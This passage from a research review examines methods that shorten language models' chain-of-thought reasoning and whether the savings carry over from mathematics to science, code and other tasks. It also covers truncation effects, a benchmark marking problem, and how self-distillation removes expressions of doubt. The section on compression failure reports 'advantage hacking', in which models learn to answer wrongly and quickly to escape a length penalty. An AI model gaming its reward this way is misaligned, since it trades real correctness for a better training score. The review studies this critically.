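| GPQA-Diamond | Science | −34.8% | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) | General knowledge | −33.4% | +1.1 |
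| IFEval | Instruction following | −22.8% | +0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Code | −31.8% | +3.7 |
| ZebraLogic (Zebra Puzzles) | Logic | −22.1% | −1.3 |

The average reduction was 29% on the five other tests and 37% on the two mathematics tests, so most of the saving carried over. Accuracy held up at least as well outside mathematics as within it. VeriThinker showed the opposite pattern in Aggarwal and colleagues' retest.

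Before compression, many of the model's code answers hit the length limit and were cut off, which made them wrong however good the reasoning was. Li and colleagues report that about 18% of these answers fit within the limit after compression and received full credit, so the 3.7-point gain on code does not show that the model became better at programming. If the newly completed answers account for the whole gain, about a fifth of all code answers had been cut off before compression.

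The gain therefore depends on the limit. *MiMo* (2025), the original report on the model, used a limit of 32,768 tokens for code, mathematics and science. With a higher limit, the original model would have finished more of its answers, and some or all of the gain might have disappeared. The gain is still real for users who must work within a fixed limit.

Truncation may also explain the smaller gains on MMLU-Redux and IFEval. *MiMo* used a limit of only 8,192 tokens for tests outside those three fields, and Li and colleagues attribute accuracy gains in general to fewer cut-off answers. The average change in accuracy on the four tests other than code is close to zero, which is still a good result for answers that are 28% shorter.

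Outside mathematics, the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic had the smallest reduction in length and the largest loss of accuracy. These puzzles may involve less unnecessary reasoning to begin with. The loss of 1.3 points on this one test could also be chance, and a single type of puzzle is weak evidence about logic in general. The tests did not include planning or everyday commonsense questions.

Li and colleagues also studied tool-using agents with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that a model solves over many steps. For this experiment, they used a model they had compressed without tools by training it on mathematics, code and logic, so the results cannot show whether compression learned on mathematics alone carries over to agents.

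Xiaomi has since used a similar penalty to train its own agents. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the penalty applies only when the share of successful attempts passes a chosen threshold, which need not be 100%. Successful attempts then lose reward if they are too long compared with a chosen percentile of the successful lengths. *MiMo-V2.6* describes the penalty as improving generalization, but 68% of the training tasks were coding and others involved tool use, design and cybersecurity, so Xiaomi did not have to rely on transfer from mathematics.

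### What remains after further accuracy training

Li and colleagues' full recipe shortens outputs much less than its compression phase alone. They ran the recipe twice in succession on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model with 30 billion parameters. In the first round, 15 steps of compression cut average length by 21% and accuracy by less than a point. After another 145 steps of accuracy training, accuracy had recovered, but the reduction in length was down to 10%. After the second round, accuracy was more than a point above its starting level, and the reduction in length was only 3%.

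MiMo-7B-RL followed the same pattern in a separate run. Twenty steps of compression made its answers 16% shorter. Another 90 steps of accuracy training then raised accuracy by about a point, but left answers only 3% shorter than at the start. The 20–40% saving in the paper's abstract therefore describes a model that stopped training after the compression phase.

These final savings come from mathematics problems. The results in other fields come from a model that had not yet returned to accuracy training, so they do not show how much of the saving in those fields would remain after it. More of the saving might remain on easy tasks. In both models, the shortest answers on the mathematics tests became much shorter during compression and stayed short afterwards, while answers to the hardest problems remained long throughout. The average saving on AIME, where most problems are hard, could therefore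 understate the lasting saving on everyday questions.

During compression, the larger model also began to write in fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd" and used "but" less often. Full sentences and "but" returned with accuracy training. Some of the temporary shortening therefore came from terser wording, which does not necessarily mean fewer steps of reasoning.

### How compression fails

If compression continues for too long, accuracy collapses. Li and colleagues trained an earlier version of the 7-billion-parameter model with mastered problems making up 10%, 20%, 40% or 90% of each batch. Accuracy eventually collapsed in all four runs, and it collapsed sooner in those with more mastered problems. The collapsed models gave wrong answers without any reasoning.

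Li and colleagues call this advantage hacking. They say the model learns to fail a problem quickly because that brings a better result than solving it and receiving a length penalty. This can't be the full explanation, because the algorithm compares attempts only within the same problem. In the example above, a single wrong attempt would score 0 while the other seven scored 1, so training would strongly discourage the wrong attempt.

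The paper's account does explain why the collapse is hard to reverse. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, they all earn 0, so training has no better attempt to reinforce and nothing pushes the model back toward longer reasoning. The collapse more likely starts when brevity learned on mastered problems spreads to harder ones, where the model then fails more often. If so, the collapse and the savings in other fields have the same cause, because in both cases the model applies its new brevity beyond the problems where training rewarded it.

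*Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes another risk of rewarding brevity, which is that training can discourage long correct attempts on easy problems. Vollmer trained Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 16 attempts per problem, with a reward of 1 for correct attempts up to the median length, 0.5 for longer correct ones and 0 for wrong ones. When 10 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.47, so a long correct attempt scores above average and training slightly favours it. When 11 are correct, the average is 0.53, so the same attempt scores below average and training makes it less likely.

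A version of Logos trained this way on mathematics and science first regained some accuracy it had lost in an earlier stage. Then, as more problems became easy, its score fell from 41.4% to 34.3% on GPQA-Diamond in 28 steps, and from 42.4% to 24.2% on a mathematics competition. Vollmer attributes the decline to training that discouraged long correct attempts, and proposes never discouraging a correct attempt. Other versions were trained with this change, but the version that declined was not retrained with it, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

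The same pressure is always present in Li and colleagues' method, because their gate opens only when every attempt is correct. The gate protects long reasoning on problems the model sometimes gets wrong, but not on problems it always gets right, even if harder problems need the same way of reasoning.

### Why the saving might carry over

Li and colleagues argue that a length penalty should adapt to each problem and apply only after the model has mastered that problem. A uniform penalty may discourage reasoning that hard problems need, and may have no effect on easy problems whose answers are already below the limit. A model trained with the penalty they propose could instead learn the more general habit of stopping once it has a reliable answer, which would also be useful on science questions.

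Their experiments don't test this explanation. They ran the uniform penalties and the hard limit only on AIME, so they cannot show that those methods carry over less well to other tasks. Their method also differs from the uniform penalties both in having a gate and in setting a separate target for each problem. They call the gate essential but never removed it while keeping everything else the same.

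*HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. Its method also trains only on mathematics and takes its target from the median length of the correct attempts, but it has no mastery gate. Correct attempts at or above the median length receive no reward, just like wrong ones. The team, from the carmaker Li Auto, compared the method with ThinkPrune, which sets a hard length limit on all problems and tightens it in stages. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-9B.

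| Test | HMPO, length | HMPO, accuracy (points) | ThinkPrune, length | ThinkPrune, accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | −32% | −0.6 | −51% | −11.5 |
| AIME 2026 | −37% | −0.1 | −57% | −12.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | −61% | −0.3 | −74% | −9.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | −34% | +0.8 | −58% | −0.8 |
| IFEval | −41% | +0.2 | −64% | −2.2 |

HMPO's savings carried over to code, science and instruction following with almost no loss of accuracy, so this transfer does not require a mastery gate. The code result also supports the explanation that Li and colleagues' accuracy rose because fewer answers were cut off. Zheng and colleagues allowed up to 256,000 tokens, which should have left few answers cut off, and shortening the answers by 61% did not improve accuracy.

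ThinkPrune also shortened outputs on other tasks, although it used a uniform length limit. Its losses were largest in mathematics and code and small in science and instruction following, so the limit was not most harmful outside mathematics. However, ThinkPrune removed more text than HMPO on every test, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that it was trained past the best stopping point.

A more controlled experiment changed only HMPO's target. With a fixed target of 12,000 tokens, the model saved 12% across the five tests and lost 0.7 points of accuracy on average. With the median as the target and the same reward settings, it saved 43% and lost 1.7 points. The fixed target had little effect because many answers were already below it, whereas the median kept falling as answers became shorter. This supports the part of Li and colleagues' argument about adapting the target to each problem, at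 least as an explanation of the savings. It does not show that an adaptive target preserves accuracy better, because the two versions saved such different amounts.

The choice of training problems may matter as much as the penalty. In the earlier stage of Logos's training, Vollmer tightened the length limit as the model improved. About three-quarters of the problems were formatting and tool-calling tasks that needed only 150 to 400 tokens, and the rest were mathematics. The training included no science problems, yet the typical answer on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, became 5.2 times shorter. Accuracy there fell from 52.0% to 43.4%. It also fell from 60.0% to 40.0% on AIME, while the IFEval score rose by 13.4 points. Training on mathematics may be a relatively safe way to shorten answers because many of the problems still require long reasoning, which training mostly on formatting does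 little to preserve.

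## What authors report when they test their own methods outside mathematics

Like Li and colleagues, researchers in six other papers from 2026 used their own methods to compress a model's reasoning on mathematics and then tested it on other tasks. Five of the papers report shorter answers to science, code or general questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the sixth, three of the four models wrote more outside mathematics than they had before training.

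### What the models trained on

Four of the papers use DeepScaleR, the collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems on which Zhang and colleagues trained AdaptThink. *SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, whose method is called SWAP, use the whole collection. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) uses a sample of 13,000 problems. (The Hu and colleagues who wrote *Breaking Barriers* are a different group.)

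In *PACE*, Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026) say they trained only on mathematics, but they do not break down the Skywork collection that supplied the problems. Their training was probably all mathematical, because their reward compares a final answer with a reference answer, which suits mathematics problems but not programs.

*Hint Tuning* uses s1K, a dataset that draws on 16 sources and is not all mathematics. One of the published training examples asks for the mean speed of molecules in radon gas. The method's training data therefore includes some physics, a subject that GPQA also tests.

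### Three ways to decide what is too long

SmartThinker estimates, for each problem, the length at which the model is most likely to be right. It does this by comparing all of the model's attempts with the correct ones:

best length = (*s*² × *m*correct − *s*correct² × *m*) / (*s*² − *s*correct²)

Here *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the lengths of all attempts, and *m*correct and *s*correct are the same figures for the correct attempts. If all attempts average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and the correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, the best length is about 4,670 tokens. The formula assumes that lengths follow a bell curve and that correct attempts vary less in length than attempts in general.

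The method penalizes only correct attempts that exceed this length, and it limits the penalty so that no correct attempt scores below the group's average. Vollmer proposed nearly the same safeguard. When every attempt is correct, the limit falls to zero and the method applies no penalty, whereas Li and colleagues apply a penalty only in that case. Both this method and theirs shortened answers outside mathematics, so the transfer does not seem to depend on penalizing length only when every attempt is correct.

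*Correct, Concise and Complete* uses a penalty to discourage rechecking after a correct answer. The penalty is the share of tokens written after the correct answer first appears, so a model that reaches the answer at 1,000 tokens and stops at 4,000 loses 0.75 of its reward. The method does not penalize a model for correcting an earlier mistake.

Hint Tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning. It gives a model without a long chain of thought increasing amounts of the reasoning model's chain, from the beginning, until the first model answers correctly. It then trains the reasoning model on that opening part followed by the answer. If the first model answers correctly without any of the chain, a stock phrase such as "I don't need deep thinking" replaces the chain, and the full answer follows. If the first model still fails with help, the training example keeps the whole chain.

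The other three methods are closer to the length penalties described earlier. PACE relaxes its penalty on problems the model often gets wrong, ExpThink compares each answer with the shortest correct one found so far in training, and SWAP puts most of the penalty on steps that do little to raise the model's probability of the correct answer.

### The results

Each cell shows the change in accuracy, in points, followed by the change in tokens. The *Correct, Concise and Complete* results are for the version also trained to omit the summary before its final answer. Hint Tuning's token counts cover only the thinking text.

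| Method | Parameters (billions) | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 1.5 | +3.1 (−37%) | +1.1 (−26%) | IFEval +4.6 (−15%) |
| PACE | 7 | +0.6 (−33%) | +1.8 (−31%) | IFEval +0.6 (−26%) |
| SmartThinker | 1.5 | not tested | +1.2 (−28%) | MMLU +0.5 (−41%), HumanEval +0.6 (−35%) |
| SmartThinker | 4 | not tested | +0.3 (−24%) | MMLU +0.3 (−27%), HumanEval +0.8 (−30%) |
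| ExpThink | 1.5 | +9.4 (−62%) | +0.9 (−26%) | MMLU +5.4 (−63%) |
| ExpThink | 7 | +12.0 (−61%) | +1.6 (−30%) | MMLU +1.2 (−62%) |
| SWAP | 1.5 | +3.7 (−51%) | +2.5 (−41%) | none |
| SWAP | 7 | +1.8 (−51%) | −0.6 (−45%) | none |
| *Correct, Concise and Complete* | 8 | +3.0 (−32%) | −1.8 (−8%) | CommonsenseQA +0.7 (−45%), LongBench v2 −2.1 (−14%) |
| Hint Tuning | 4 | +1.0 (−13%) | −0.8 (−24%) | none |
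| Hint Tuning | 7 | −1.5 (+23%) | +0.4 (+41%) | none |
| Hint Tuning | 14 | −2.0 (+34%) | +4.4 (+28%) | none |
| Hint Tuning | 32 | +2.5 (+44%) | +9.3 (+17%) | none |

Apart from Hint Tuning, the table contains 26 comparisons. The output became shorter in all of them, and accuracy fell in only three, by at most 2.1 points. Measured by average length across each group of tests, the savings outside mathematics were 56% to 86% as large as those in mathematics, depending on the method and the model. SmartThinker's 1.5-billion-parameter model, for instance, produced 48% fewer tokens on mathematics and 31% fewer on the other tests.

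Savings were usually smallest on code. *Correct, Concise and Complete* attributes its small savings on code and long documents to training mainly on mathematics. There may also be less to cut from answers to coding problems, because the program usually appears near the end of the output, leaving few tokens after the first correct answer.

There is little evidence about larger models. *Correct, Concise and Complete* also applied its method to Qwen3-32B, where average length fell by 40% and accuracy by 2.6 points. This was the largest reduction in length and one of the two largest losses in accuracy among the four models tested. The averages combine three mathematics tests with four others, so they don't show how much of the accuracy loss occurred outside mathematics.

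### Why Hint Tuning made some models write more

The Hint Tuning method cut the thinking text on mathematics by about 30% on average, but lengthened it on both science and code for every model except the smallest. *Hint Tuning* presents this as a strength, arguing that the model has learned where compression is safe and reasons more fully elsewhere.

The extra thinking text probably comes from fine-tuning on long solutions, not from a learned judgement about unfamiliar tasks. The same paper also reports results for models fine-tuned on long, unshortened solutions to the s1K problems. In all eight combinations of model and test, their thinking text changed in the same direction as Hint Tuning's, becoming shorter for the 4-billion-parameter model and longer for the other three. The 9.3-point gain on code has a similar explanation, because the 32-billion-parameter model gained 9.0 points from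 the unshortened solutions.

The saving on mathematics is also uncertain. In the training solutions that begin with the stock phrase, the median length is 2 tokens for the thinking text and 3,882 for the answer that follows. The model may have learned to move its reasoning into the answer, which the published counts exclude. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the answer as well.

### A science score below chance

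ExpThink's gains on GPQA-Diamond are the largest in the table. The smaller model rose from 16.0% to 25.4%, which Bian and colleagues attribute to a reduction in excessive deliberation. But random guessing on the 198 questions would average 25% and usually score between 19% and 31%. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't explain a score as low as 16.0%, and 25.4% is no better than guessing.

Other teams measured much higher scores for the same unmodified model, 33.2% in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and 36.3% in tests by Feng and colleagues. Truncation is an obvious possible cause of the difference, because Bian and colleagues stopped answers at 16,384 tokens, while Feng and colleagues allowed about twice as many.

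Truncation can't explain most of the gap. For truncation alone to lower the score from 36.3% to 16.0%, more than half of the correct answers would have to be longer than 16,384 tokens. But answers in Feng and colleagues' test averaged 9,342 tokens, and correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones.

Results for four earlier compression methods (LC-R1, Laser, AdaptThink and JET) also suggest another cause. At the same model size, they scored 22–24% in Bian and colleagues' tests and 34–36% in SWAP's. Their answers in Bian and colleagues' tests averaged only 4,000 to 6,600 tokens, so the limit should have affected them much less than the unmodified model. Something else apparently lowered their scores by 10 to 14 points. The unmodified model scored 17 points lower in Bian and colleagues' tests than in SWAP's, and truncation perhaps accounts for 5 of those points.

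The most likely cause is that the marking program often failed to find a chosen option in the output. If about 36% of the unmodified model's readable answers are correct, a score of 16% means that the program could read fewer than half of the model's answers. The MMLU results also support this explanation. Bian and colleagues measured 38.8% for the unmodified model and Hu and colleagues measured 46.0%, although its answers averaged almost the same length in both tests (1,680 and 1,686 tokens). Truncation would probably have made the lengths differ more. Bian and colleagues do not report how many answers were unreadable or cut off on either test, so this explanation remains an inference.

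The real improvement in science is probably much smaller than 9.4 points. In SWAP's tests, the four earlier methods raised the GPQA score by only 1 to 3 points, compared with 6 to 8 in Bian and colleagues' tests. The larger ExpThink model's gain is probably overstated too. Its score rose from 35.2% to 47.2%, but three other papers measured 48.0%, 49.3% and 53.5% for the model before any compression. ExpThink's saving of about 60% of tokens does not depend on how the answers were marked in the same way, and it is still substantial even if accuracy only held steady.

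Baselines for code vary almost as much. The unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model scored between 12.8% and 24.2% on LiveCodeBench in four of the papers, partly because they used different versions of the test and different length limits. The gains from compression in those papers were 0.9 to 2.5 points. Scores are therefore comparable only within a single paper, where the researchers tested both models in the same way.

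### The tests that recur and those that are missing

LiveCodeBench appears in all six papers and GPQA in five. MMLU appears in two, while HumanEval, IFEval, CommonsenseQA and LongBench v2 appear in one each. None of the six includes logic puzzles, planning or spatial problems. VeriThinker and model merging lost accuracy on similar kinds of task in Aggarwal and colleagues' retest.

Hu and colleagues also list MathQA among their four tests outside the training domain, but it consists of mathematics word problems. Both models had their largest percentage saving on it. Without it, the average saving falls from 36% to 31% for the smaller model and from 27% to 26% for the larger one, so the main finding still holds.

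Even the science results may partly reflect mathematical reasoning, since both Bian and colleagues and Feng and colleagues illustrate their GPQA results with physics calculations. Feng and colleagues' example is a question about how fast particles move after a proton and an antiproton annihilate. The unmodified model wrote 12,781 tokens, concluded that its equations had no real solution, and then chose the correct answer, 0.77 times the speed of light, as the most reasonable option. A model can thus get a multiple-choice question right even when its reasoning fails, so these tests may miss some of the damage when compression removes useful steps.

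LongBench v2 is the only test of long documents. Its 503 questions concern texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, including sets of documents, long dialogues and collections of code. The version of the method in the table lost 2.1 points, from 39.7% to 37.6%, and the other version lost 0.6. Losses this small could be due to chance, but long documents still deserve more attention because a model may need to reread a document for reasons that don't arise in a short mathematics problem.

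Scores on some common tests also fall little when compression harms a model's reasoning. *Correct, Concise and Complete* compared its method with a penalty that depends only on where an answer's length falls between the shortest and longest attempts at the same problem. With that penalty, Qwen3-8B lost 18.3 points on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, but only 3.7 on LiveCodeBench and 1.7 on GPQA-Diamond, and it gained 0.2 on CommonsenseQA. A stable CommonsenseQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model can still reason through a hard problem in another field.

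The same experiments show that the best method on mathematics is not necessarily the best on other tasks. Training with a plain 8,000-token limit gave lower accuracy than both versions of the new method on the three mathematics tests, apart from a tie with one version on MATH500. On code and long documents, it gave higher accuracy than both versions and used fewer tokens.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | LongBench v2 |
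|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.5% (17,402 tokens) | 73.1% (10,261) | 39.7% (2,980) |
| Plain 8,000-token limit | 61.9% (12,758) | 73.1% (8,772) | 39.9% (2,332) |
| New method, keeping the summary | 63.9% (13,017) | 71.7% (9,089) | 39.1% (2,634) |
| New method, without the summary | 62.4% (11,965) | 71.3% (9,416) | 37.6% (2,559) |

*Correct, Concise and Complete* ranks the methods by a combined score based on the overthinking-adjusted accuracy metric from Aggarwal and colleagues. By definition, that score cannot exceed plain accuracy, yet the unmodified model scores 94.3 on LiveCodeBench with an accuracy of 73.1%. The separate figures for accuracy and length are safer to use.

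### How much the agreement is worth

Researchers who test their own methods can choose which tests to run, which results to publish and which trained version to present. A team whose method failed on logic puzzles could omit those results without readers knowing. Feng and colleagues themselves call for broader and more systematic tests of when adaptive compression transfers.

Authors can choose which tests to report, but nearly all of them report LiveCodeBench and GPQA, so leaving either out would be conspicuous. The papers also include some unflattering results, such as Hint Tuning's longer outputs and the plain limit's better results on code. Several teams using different rewards found much the same thing, which would be surprising if each result came from a lucky choice of tests.

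However, the teams are less independent than one might expect from the number of papers. *PACE* and *Hint Tuning* share an author, Shuo Shang, and two of the other papers have authors who worked at Amazon. Four of the six use DeepScaleR for training. Every model in the table is either a Qwen model or a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and small models of the second kind are known to write a lot of unnecessary text. The agreement is good evidence that compression trained on mathematics can shorten these models' answers to science and code questions without much harm, but much weaker evidence about other model families or kinds of reasoning.

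A team's tests of rival methods are more convincing than tests of its own, because it has no reason to flatter its competitors. In SWAP's tests, all six rival methods applied to the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on GPQA than the unmodified model, with 18–38% fewer tokens. On code, three of the six scored lower. LC-R1, which rewards short answers and penalizes unnecessary rechecking, lost 2.5 points on code at 1.5 billion parameters and 3.6 at 7 billion. Bian and colleagues found that the same method lost 3.3 and 3.0 points on LiveCodeBench. Both teams thus found that a method can maintain a model's accuracy on science questions and still make it worse at programming.

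## A training technique that helped in chemistry and failed in mathematics

Self-distillation offers a test of transfer in the other direction, from science to mathematics. In this technique, a model learns to match a copy of itself that has seen the solution. One version made answers shorter and more accurate in chemistry. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied that version to mathematics in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* Answers again became shorter, but accuracy fell.

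### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

The model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers a question in the ordinary way. The teacher is the same model with a correct solution added to its prompt. It writes no answer of its own. Instead, it processes the student's answer and gives, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing

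loss = Σₜ KL( *p*(next token | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁) ‖ *p*(next token | *x*, *c*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁) )

where *x* is the question, *y* is the student's answer, *c* is the extra information in the teacher's prompt, and the sum runs over every position *t* in the answer. KL is the same divergence that Huan and colleagues used to measure drift. Each update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, so only the student moves.

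Suppose that after a line of algebra the student assigns a probability of 30% to "Wait" and 70% to "So". The teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, assigns them 5% and 95%. The divergence at that position is about 0.32, and training makes the student less likely to write "Wait" there. The loss has no length term, so any shortening is a side effect.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes SDPO, the version used in chemistry. The teacher receives one of the student's own successful attempts at the same question or, in programming, feedback such as an error message. The paper compares SDPO with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards correct final answers. GRPO assigns the same credit or blame to every token in an answer, whereas SDPO can single out the tokens where the teacher disagrees with the student.

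### Shorter and better in chemistry

Hübotter and colleagues trained two models on undergraduate-level science questions and on choosing the right call to a software tool. The table gives the best accuracy (%) each method reached within five hours of training.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, untrained | GRPO | SDPO | Olmo3-7B-Instruct, untrained | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.2 | 74.5 | 80.9 | 22.8 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
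| Physics | 59.2 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 37.7 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 30.8 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 16.2 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 58.9 | 77.1 | 78.4 | 36.7 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 57.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 39.3 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO's answers were up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's. Its accuracy advantage comes almost entirely from chemistry. Averaged over all ten results, SDPO scores about 70% and GRPO about 67%, but without chemistry the averages are 67.4% and 67.1%. Matching GRPO's accuracy with much shorter answers would still be a large efficiency gain.

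### Shorter and worse in mathematics

Kim and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 mathematics problems from DAPO-Math-17k and tested them on AIME 2024 and an easier competition, AMC 2023. With R1-7B, GRPO raised AIME accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO lowered AIME accuracy by about 40% in relative terms, to roughly 32%, and lowered AMC accuracy by about 15%.

Qwen3-1.7B lost 46% of its AIME score and Qwen3-8B lost 12%, both with long reasoning switched on. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct also fell below its starting score. SDPO had more than tripled that same model's chemistry score, so the choice of model can't explain the difference between the two fields.

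SDPO training sometimes helped in mathematics. With long reasoning switched off, it raised Qwen3-8B's score on AMC from 67% to 73% and made its answers about half as long, although GRPO raised the score far more by making answers longer. On AIME, which is harder, SDPO lowered the score slightly, from 25% to 23%. The harm therefore depends on difficulty even within mathematics, and a team that tested only on AMC could have reported a success.

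Poorly chosen settings do not obviously explain the failure either. Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher slowly follow the student during training, but Kim and colleagues kept it fixed because that gave better results in mathematics. When the teacher followed the student, answers became even shorter and accuracy fell further, probably because a more confident student produced a more confident teacher. Lowering the learning rate tenfold only delayed the decline.

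### What the solution does to expressions of doubt

Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to doubt disappearing from the model's reasoning. They count ten words as signs of doubt: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". They took 100 problems that R1-7B had solved in one to four of eight attempts, then had it answer them again with different amounts of help in the prompt.

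| Help in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Full solution, with its chain of thought | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| Solution without its chain of thought | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows that doubt fell by a larger proportion than the length of the text. In the third row, the most surprising, a solution without its chain of thought took up only about 640 tokens and more than doubled accuracy, yet the model wrote almost as much as before and expressed almost as much doubt. Most of the doubt therefore disappears only when the model can follow reasoning already worked out in detail, and knowing how the problem comes out is not enough.

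A student model has no solution to follow during a test. To see how learning the confident style anyway affects a model, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned R1-7B on 800 of its own correct answers written without help, and separately on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in the prompt.

| Test (% correct) | Before training | Trained on unguided answers | Trained on solution-guided answers |
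|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

Fine-tuning itself did little harm, since training on the unguided answers barely changed the scores. Training on the guided answers lowered them sharply, even though every one of those answers was correct. But the guided answers were also about a sixth as long (2,000 tokens against 12,000), so they lacked working as well as expressions of doubt, and this experiment doesn't show which omission caused the drop.

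Evidence from SDPO points more specifically to doubt. The average divergence between student and teacher at doubt words ranged from 1.9 times the usual level for one form of "Wait" to 6.8 times for one form of "Hmm". A language model counted hedges of every kind, not only the ten words, and found 21.4 per answer before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO. R1-7B's next-token probabilities also became more concentrated after SDPO, so the model had become more confident as well as changing its wording.

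One AIME problem that the SDPO model got wrong asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as three-digit numbers, add up to 999 and the columns, read as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. The model worked out that each column's digits must add up to 9 and that the top row's digits must add up to 8. It then used only the first condition and answered 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. Checking the grid with 000 above 999 would have exposed the mistake, because its columns add up to 27. The GRPO model, which repeatedly rechecked its conditions, used both and got the correct answer, 45.

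### Whether losing doubt causes the errors

In a companion paper by much the same team, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) test the effect of doubt more directly. They argue that many wrong answers contain no visible contradiction. Each step seems to follow from the last, so nothing prompts the model to go back unless it questions its work without a specific reason.

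The researchers took failed attempts by two Qwen3 base models on three mathematics tests, cut each one off partway through, and inserted a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. The phrase did not indicate where the error was. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the correct answer. Some would have done so without the phrase, because the model was getting another try. To account for this, the researchers also let the models continue without a phrase. When the cut came 90% of the way through, almost none of the attempts without a phrase reached the correct answer, while those with a phrase did so more often.

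Blocking doubt words during generation had the opposite effect, lowering the accuracy of two larger DeepSeek-distilled models by around 10%. The models sometimes expressed doubt in other words, so the test may understate how much removing doubt lowers accuracy.

In a third experiment, the team told each model to proceed without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned it on 800 of its correct solutions. No model saw a reference solution, so the training text could not depend on hidden information. This avoids one weakness of the comparison between guided and unguided answers.

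| Model | AIME 2024 before (%) | After training on solutions without doubt (%) | Problems lost, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 2 |
| R1-7B | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.0 | 43.3 | 11 |

The last column is calculated from the scores, which appear to come from a single attempt at each problem. The small losses of the first three models could be chance, but the largest model's loss is harder to attribute to chance. The solutions that expressed no doubt may also have been shorter, so even this experiment does not fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length.

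Doubt is also often wasteful. When reasoning models questioned their work without having found an error, the work was wrong in only 24.4% of cases on average. Removing the doubts in the other three-quarters of cases would save tokens without losing corrections. Chen and colleagues' VeriThinker tries to do roughly this by teaching a model to recognize correct work. SDPO's teacher has the solution in its prompt, so it needs few doubts itself and has no comparable way to identify which ones the student will need.

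*Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a simple link between doubt words and accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B by self-distillation but ignored the teacher at some positions, chosen by how uncertain the student was. Almost all doubt words occur in the more uncertain half of positions.

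| Training | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 38.1 |
| Self-distillation at every position | 7.9 | 33.9 |
| Ignoring the teacher at the most uncertain 20% | 9.8 | 31.4 |
| Ignoring the teacher at the most uncertain 50% | 10.7 | 33.9 |
| Ignoring the teacher at the least uncertain 50% | 7.6 | 31.9 |

Ignoring the teacher at the most uncertain half of positions fully restored the model's use of doubt words but recovered none of the lost accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain that the model also lost the teacher's corrections at those positions. That can't fully explain the low accuracy, because the untrained model had received no corrections and still scored 38.1%. Training at the remaining positions must have done some other harm, unless the differences are due to chance. The model may have kept producing "wait" without doing anything useful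 afterwards. Word counts are a poor measure of whether a model catches its errors.

The paper's own remedy mixes the untrained model's probabilities into the teacher's wherever the teacher seems likely to suppress expressions of doubt. Models trained this way scored up to 4.1 points higher on average across several mathematics tests than models trained with ordinary self-distillation.

### How many different problems the model trains on

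Kim and colleagues suggest that losing doubt hurts a model in mathematics but not in chemistry because the chemistry questions are so alike. The 2,400 questions come in six types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and Hübotter and colleagues trained on 90% of them and tested on the rest. A model that has practised one procedure hundreds of times has little need to check whether it is the right one. In programming, Hübotter's team used the same 131 problems for training and testing, though the tests included extra hidden checks. The mathematics problems are far more varied, and the competition tests contain new ones.

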